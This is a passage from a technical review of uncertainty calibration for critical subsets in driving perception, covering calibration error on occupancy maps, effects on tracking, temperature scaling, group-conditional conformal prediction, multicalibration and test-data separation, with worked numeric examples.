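| All cells of the map | 0.00035 | Probabilities too high | 0.000013 |
| Detected pedestrians | 0.184 | Probabilities too high | 0.110 |
| Undetected pedestrian in the area ahead | 0.011 | Too low in most bins | 0.069 |

Empty cells dilute the ECE of the whole map, and the ECE on the 13,810 detections alone is about 500 times as high. The original model also overestimated the probability that the pedestrians it detected were real and, in most bins, underestimated the probability that it had missed a pedestrian ahead.

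Correcting the cells' probabilities improved the ECE of the whole map by a factor of 27 but made the ECE in the area ahead six times worse, because the probabilities there were now too high. An area of 10 by 20 metres contains 800 cells, so small errors add up. If each cell's probability is too high by 0.0004, the area's probability is too high by 800 × 0.0004 / 5 = 0.064. A correction fitted to the whole map may be right on average but leave the probabilities on the road too high, since pedestrians are more common on pavements than in front of a moving car.

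An overestimate of this size would make the output hard to use. The 4,096 test frames contained only 30 undetected pedestrians in the area, so the true frequency was at most 0.7%, but an ECE of 0.069 implies an average stated probability of at least 6%. A planner that slowed down whenever the risk exceeded 5%, for instance, could slow down for an empty road much of the time.

The original ECE of 0.011 is also hard to interpret because so few pedestrians went undetected. A model that always predicted a probability of zero would have had a lower ECE, about 0.007, but would never have given a warning. The predicted probabilities can be too low by at most 0.007 on average, so part of the 0.011 must come from bins where they were too high. A third version, with a correction fitted to the area's own probabilities, had an ECE of 0.003, about what a calibrated model would get by chance with this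 many frames.

Kängsepp and Kull call for more data. Their frames are about one second apart, so the same pedestrian can appear in several of them, and the number of independent cases is probably below 30. The area is also only a rough substitute for criticality, because it has the same size at every speed and leaves out a pedestrian on the pavement who is about to cross. The study shows that calibration on the whole map and calibration in front of the car can change in opposite directions, but it cannot show how large the error in front of the car usually is.

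### Effects on tracking and planning

Miscalibration matters only if it changes what the vehicle does, and few studies have examined its downstream effects. Küppers examined its effect on tracking, using a Faster R-CNN detector on driving videos. One filter combined the confidences from successive frames into a probability that an object exists, and a Kalman filter used the position uncertainties. He reports that calibrating the detector's outputs significantly improved tracking.

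Errors in confidence can grow in such a filter. Suppose a detector reports an object in three successive frames, each time with a confidence of 0.90, when only 70% of such detections are correct. A filter that starts from even odds and treats the frames as independent multiplies together the 9-to-1 odds from each frame, which gives a 99.9% probability that the object exists. With calibrated confidences of 0.70, the result would be 93%.

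Underconfidence grows in the same way. If the detector reports a half-hidden pedestrian three times at 0.40 and the correct confidence is 0.60, the filter computes 23% instead of 77%. It might then delete the track of a real person. Treating the frames as independent makes both errors worse, because a detector's errors tend to repeat from frame to frame.

Shu and colleagues estimated how long a forecast remains usable for planning. They converted the widths of the intervals into a risk score between 0 and 1 and treated the forecast as unreliable once the score passed 0.8. With 80% intervals, the usable part of the eight-second forecast was 3.9 seconds in normal driving, 2.5 seconds in the "roundabout" scenes, 1.1 seconds at intersections and 0.8 seconds during lane changes, in which time a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 11 metres.

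These times depend strongly on the settings. With 90% intervals, the usable part of the forecast in normal driving falls from 3.9 seconds to 1.0, which is less than the 1.5 seconds for the "roundabout" scenes. Shu and colleagues did not connect the intervals to a planner, so they did not test whether a vehicle would drive more safely if it ignored the later part of a forecast.

The direct evidence on planning still comes from simulations like those of Serfling and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues. In their simulations, both groups misstated the uncertainty for road users regardless of their distance from the planned path. The results therefore do not show how much safer a vehicle would become if only the uncertainties of critical objects were corrected, or how large an error in those uncertainties a planner can tolerate.

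## Can a miscalibrated subset be corrected?

Developers can correct a model's uncertainty estimates after training, without changing the model, by using held-out cases with known answers. The simplest methods apply the same correction to every output, so they help a critical subset only if its calibration error resembles that of the rest of the data.

### One correction for all outputs

Temperature scaling, the most common of these methods, divides the raw scores by a single number $T$ before the softmax:

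$$v_c = \frac{\exp(a_c/T)}{\sum_k \exp(a_k/T)}$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidences and a $T$ below 1 raises them. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on the held-out data. If a detector is overconfident everywhere, this single $T$ can also improve calibration on the critical subset.

Fitting a single temperature $T$ to the whole set can't help in the earlier example of 10,000 detections at a confidence of 0.90, where accuracy was 0.91 on ordinary detections and 0.60 on critical ones. For a yes-or-no output, the best $T$ for the whole set is 0.98, which raises every confidence to 0.904 and widens the gap on the critical detections from 0.300 to 0.304. Calibrating the critical detections alone would require a $T$ of 5.4.

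*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) reports that the best temperature was 1.0, meaning no change, for all three text classifiers tested. One of them was nevertheless miscalibrated, mainly on comments about particular groups of people.

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested whether a temperature carries over to new kinds of object. They trained image classifiers to recognise broad categories from some subtypes, such as certain breeds of dog, and tested them on other subtypes of the same categories. They fitted the temperature to familiar subtypes only. One network, ResNet-50, had these ECEs:

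| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, familiar subtypes | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet, new subtypes | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals), familiar subtypes | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| iNaturalist, new subtypes | 19.3% | 8.3% |

A temperature fitted to the new subtypes closed most of the gap, but using it requires knowing which images show a new subtype. The network's own confidence identifies these images poorly. On the ImageNet-based tests, a confidence cut-off that flagged 5% of familiar images caught only 12 to 16% of new ones. More varied training data reduced the gap somewhat. When Su and colleagues raised the number of subtypes per category from one to four without adding images, the difference in ECE between new and familiar subtypes fell from 31 to 23 percentage points.

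### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs an interval or a set of labels with a stated average coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and hold out $n$ other cases.
2. Give each held-out case a score for how badly the prediction fits the truth. For a distance, this can be the absolute error.
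3. Sort the scores and take the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted share of misses and the brackets round up.
4. For a new case, output every value whose score would be at most $\hat q$. For a distance, this is the prediction plus or minus $\hat q$.

With 199 held-out pedestrians and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 180th smallest error. If that error is 1.3 metres and the detector places a new pedestrian 12 metres ahead, the interval runs from 10.7 to 13.3 metres.

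The procedure works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 180 smallest. This holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed or the model is poor, though a poor model will have wide intervals.

For class labels, the score can be 1 minus the probability of the true class. With a threshold of 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3, so an unclear shape might get the set "pedestrian or cyclist".

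The coverage is still an average over all cases. To guarantee it for a subset, developers can apply steps 2 to 4 to that subset's cases alone. This is group-conditional calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction. Shu and colleagues used it for their driving scenarios.

### The worst-group coverage study

Octadion and colleagues measured how much separate thresholds help on two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds shows landbirds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds, which gives four groups. The researchers resampled the images so that bird and background matched 95% of the time. Waterbirds on land then made up only 2.5% of the held-out cases. In CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the groups combined hair colour with sex.

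The study used four pretrained networks and five ways of training the final layer, four of them designed to improve accuracy on the worst group. The target coverage was 90%. With ordinary training, the worst group's coverage was:

| Network | Waterbirds, shared threshold | Waterbirds, separate thresholds | CelebA, shared threshold | CelebA, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56% | 87% | 82% | 88% |
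| CLIP | 51% | 85% | 82% | 89% |
| DINOv2 | 82% | 88% | 81% | 89% |
| ViT-B/16 | 65% | 87% | 80% | 89% |

In the CLIP setting on Waterbirds, the shared threshold covered 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Separate thresholds raised the second figure to 85% without retraining. The last two CelebA rows come from models that the researchers excluded from their main analysis because the models were so inaccurate on the worst group.

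The choice of threshold mattered more than the training method. With a shared threshold, worst-group coverage differed by up to 36 percentage points between training methods, compared with at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds. Retraining a whole ResNet-50 gave the same pattern.

With separate thresholds, worst-group coverage averaged over training methods ranged from 0.856 to 0.884 across the eight settings. Most of the shortfall from 0.90 comes from reporting only the lowest of four groups, as described earlier, and the mean over the groups was 0.902. But Octadion and colleagues had specified in advance that every training method should come within 0.02 of the target, and only one setting met that criterion.

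They also varied the share of test images in which bird and background matched, from 95% to 50%. With separate thresholds, worst-group coverage varied by at most 0.024. This is encouraging for a vehicle that moves to a city with more pedestrians, but the test changed only how common each group was. If the pedestrians look different, the thresholds may no longer be right.

### Why small groups lose most

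An identity in the study explains the shortfall under a shared threshold. Let $\pi$ be the worst group's share of the held-out data. Let $F_w(\hat q)$ be the share of its scores at or below the shared threshold, which is the group's coverage, and $F_r(\hat q)$ the same for all other cases. The threshold makes the overall coverage equal to the target:

$$\pi F_w(\hat q) + (1-\pi)F_r(\hat q) = 1-\alpha$$

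Subtracting $F_w(\hat q)$ from both sides gives the shortfall:

$$(1-\alpha) - F_w(\hat q) = (1-\pi)\,\bigl[F_r(\hat q) - F_w(\hat q)\bigr]$$

In the CLIP setting, the shortfall is 0.90 − 0.51 = 0.39 and $\pi$ is 0.025, so coverage was 0.40 lower for waterbirds on land than for the other images. A group this small has almost no influence on the threshold, so its shortfall is nearly equal to the full difference. If it made up half the data, its shortfall would be half the difference.

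The difference in coverage can't exceed the largest vertical distance between the two cumulative score distributions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance $D_{\mathrm{KS}}$. The shortfall is therefore at most $(1-\pi)D_{\mathrm{KS}}$, which developers can estimate from labelled held-out cases. On Waterbirds, the shortfall was 59 to 93% of this limit.

A large group can also fall short. For two of the networks on CelebA, the worst group was blond men, who made up 47.5% of the resampled data, so their shortfall came from a difference in scores. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 7,095 cases of blond men were repeated draws from 140 photographs.

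### Groups that depend on the true label

Whether an image belongs to the group "waterbirds on land" depends partly on whether the bird is a waterbird, which the model has to determine. The method therefore tests each possible label against the threshold for the group that label would imply, so it needs the background but not the true label. For an image with a land background, it compares the score for "waterbird" with the threshold for waterbirds on land, and the score for "landbird" with the threshold for landbirds on land.

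Low coverage in such a group does not prove that the model is miscalibrated, because the true label helps determine which examples are in the group. Suppose a calibrated detector gives each of 1,000 blurred shapes a 5% probability of being a pedestrian. A prediction set containing only "no pedestrian" is then right for 95% of the shapes but for none of the pedestrians. Waterbirds likewise made up only 5% of the birds on land in the resampled data, so some of the 51% could reflect reasonable caution about a rare case.

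A separate threshold for real pedestrians would keep "pedestrian" in the set for these shapes. That limits how often the system rules out someone who is there, which is useful for safety even if the confidences are not calibrated. The limit does not apply to people for whom the detector produced no box.

### Data and membership

Every group needs its own held-out cases. A 90% threshold requires at least 9, and a 99.9% threshold at least 999, because with fewer the procedure can only output an unlimited interval. Even above the minimum, coverage depends on which cases are sampled. With 66 independent cases, the smallest group size on Waterbirds, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3.5 percentage points.

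Separate thresholds can therefore make coverage less even across groups. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted answers to an opinion survey for 12 groups with 32 to 355 held-out cases each. With their strongest model, switching to separate thresholds increased the average gap between the best- and worst-covered groups from 13.5 to 14.7 percentage points and made the prediction sets slightly larger. Much of the gap is noise from small test groups, since under a shared threshold it was only 5.6 points when each group's coverage was first averaged over 100 random splits.

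Rafe and Das also tried a compromise between the group's threshold $\hat q_g$ and the shared one:

$$\frac{n_g}{n_g+50}\,\hat q_g + \frac{50}{n_g+50}\,\hat q$$

A group with 50 cases gets the midpoint of the two. This reduced the difference to 13.3 points, barely less than with a shared threshold, and it loses the coverage guarantee for each group.

While running, the system also has to know which group each case belongs to. A vehicle can measure its own speed, but it may have to predict whether a road is wet, and that prediction can be wrong. When Octadion and colleagues predicted the background or sex from the image, worst-group coverage stayed within 0.02 of the earlier result in 30 of 34 combinations of setting and training method. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel out. If the system mistakes a critical case for an ordinary one, it uses too small a threshold, while the opposite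 mistake only makes the prediction set larger.

In *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024) study unlabelled groups. They count each case either towards its most likely group or towards all groups in proportion to their likelihood. If the groups are identified first, the total calibration error after $T$ predictions grows like $T^{2/3}$, while a method that handles all plausible groupings at once achieves $T^{1/2}$. For a million predictions, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000.

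### Coverage for every input

No useful method can guarantee the ideal of 90% coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data. Exact inputs practically never repeat, so the held-out data cannot rule out much larger errors at one particular input than at its neighbours. Barber and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, for continuous inputs, any method with such a guarantee produces intervals of infinite average length at almost every input.

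Barber and colleagues then examined the weaker goal of achieving coverage of $1-\alpha$ in every subset that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the data, however the subset is defined. A crude method achieves this by setting the overall coverage to $1-\alpha\delta$. For example, if a subset containing 10% of cases had a miss rate above 5%, its misses alone would exceed 0.5% of all cases, so 99.5% overall coverage rules this out. They proved that no assumption-free method can do substantially better.

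For a critical subset that makes up 2% of the data and a coverage target of 90%, the crude method needs 99.8% coverage overall. If errors are normally distributed, this makes every interval 1.9 times as wide as it would be at 90% coverage. The wider intervals may be acceptable in some systems, since the method protects every subset of that size, including ones nobody has thought of.

### Overlapping subsets

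Developers can avoid this drawback by naming the subsets in advance. The subsets may overlap, as "at night" and "close to the path" do. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each large enough subset and give every case the largest threshold among the subsets that contain it. If the threshold is 1.4 metres at night and 1.8 metres close to the path, a pedestrian in both gets 1.8 metres. The whole dataset counts as one of the subsets, so no case gets a smaller threshold than the one for all data. The intervals become too wide to be useful if the collection of subsets is too rich for the amount of data.

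Multicalibration does something similar for probabilities. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defines it as approximate calibration on every subset in a chosen collection. The algorithm searches for a subset and a confidence level at which the average prediction is too far from the observed frequency, shifts the predictions there, and repeats. Correcting the night cases can disturb calibration on the cases close to the path, so the algorithm may return to the same subset several times. It eventually stops because each shift reduces the squared error between the predictions and the true probabilities.

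The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of subsets, but it rises steeply as the subsets get smaller. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest bound, halving the size of the smallest subset multiplies the requirement by 64. That bound is a worst case, and they improve on it. Membership in a subset also has to be computable from the input, so the method can't correct calibration on a subset such as "frames that led to a crash".

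Octadion and colleagues list more recent conformal methods that extend coverage guarantees to overlapping groups and to cases that belong only partly to a group. Coverage within each group is still an average, so a threshold for pedestrians close to the path can cover too few children at night. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) tries to reduce such disparities.

### Local recalibration

*Local Calibration* (Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2021) offers an older alternative that needs no named subsets. It replaces each confidence with the accuracy of similar held-out cases in the same confidence bin, giving more weight to cases whose image features, computed by a pretrained network, are closer. The density-aware correction that Beemelmanns and colleagues propose for three-dimensional detectors also varies with the input.

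On ImageNet, a classifier's best-calibrated bin had an overall gap of 0.006, but the average gap around individual images was 0.041. Chance accounts for some of the difference, since accuracy is noisy in small neighbourhoods.

However, similar images aren't necessarily equally dangerous. A child on the pavement and a child stepping off it may look almost the same. The method also depends on the network placing unfamiliar objects away from familiar ones. When Su and colleagues trained networks from scratch on broad categories, new subtypes appeared slightly closer to the training data than familiar ones did. A network pretrained on ImageNet separated them better.

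### The cost of equal coverage

A drawback of equal coverage is that groups that are hard for the model get larger sets. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested the consequences with 600 people on three tasks. In one task, participants saw a photograph of someone for a second and named that person's occupation, with or without a set of suggestions from a model.

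In that task, average set sizes differed between age groups by up to 0.75 labels with a shared threshold and up to 3.16 with separate thresholds. The separate thresholds improved the odds of a correct answer by 37% for photographs of younger people and reduced them by 9% for those of older people, although the reduction was not statistically significant. In all three tasks, separate thresholds made the benefit more unequal than a shared threshold did. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equal set sizes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, reached the same conclusion with language models in place of most human participants.

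This objection is strong when a person has to choose from the set, as a remote operator of a vehicle might. It is weaker for a planner that brakes whenever the set contains "pedestrian". There, the set must include that label when a pedestrian is present, and equalising set sizes could remove it in the hardest cases. Octadion and colleagues make a similar distinction and recommend separate thresholds where coverage has to be guaranteed.

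Large sets still cause problems in driving, such as needless braking. The way to shrink them is to improve the model. With separate thresholds, the best of the specialised training methods gave the worst group smaller sets than ordinary training did in five of six settings, though the differences were too uncertain to rank the methods.

### Keeping the final test separate

A correction looks good on the data used to fit it, whether or not it works on new data. If developers lower the confidence on 200 critical detections from 0.90 to their measured accuracy of 0.60, the signed gap on those 200 becomes zero. But the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.035, so the true gap may well be several percentage points. A conformal threshold has the same problem, because it is chosen to cover about 90% of the held-out cases used to set it.

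The final test therefore needs cases from other drives. Octadion and colleagues split their images in half before resampling, so that no image appeared in both halves. Developers who adjust the correction after seeing the test result have used the test data for fitting and need a third set for testing.

Fitting and testing a correction require separate cases, which are hard to collect when critical cases are rare. Developers can use scarce data more fully by dividing the drives into five parts, fitting the correction on four, testing it on the fifth, and rotating until each part has been used for testing. The result measures how well the fitting procedure works on average. The correction used in the vehicle is fitted to all five parts, so developers need new recordings to test it independently.
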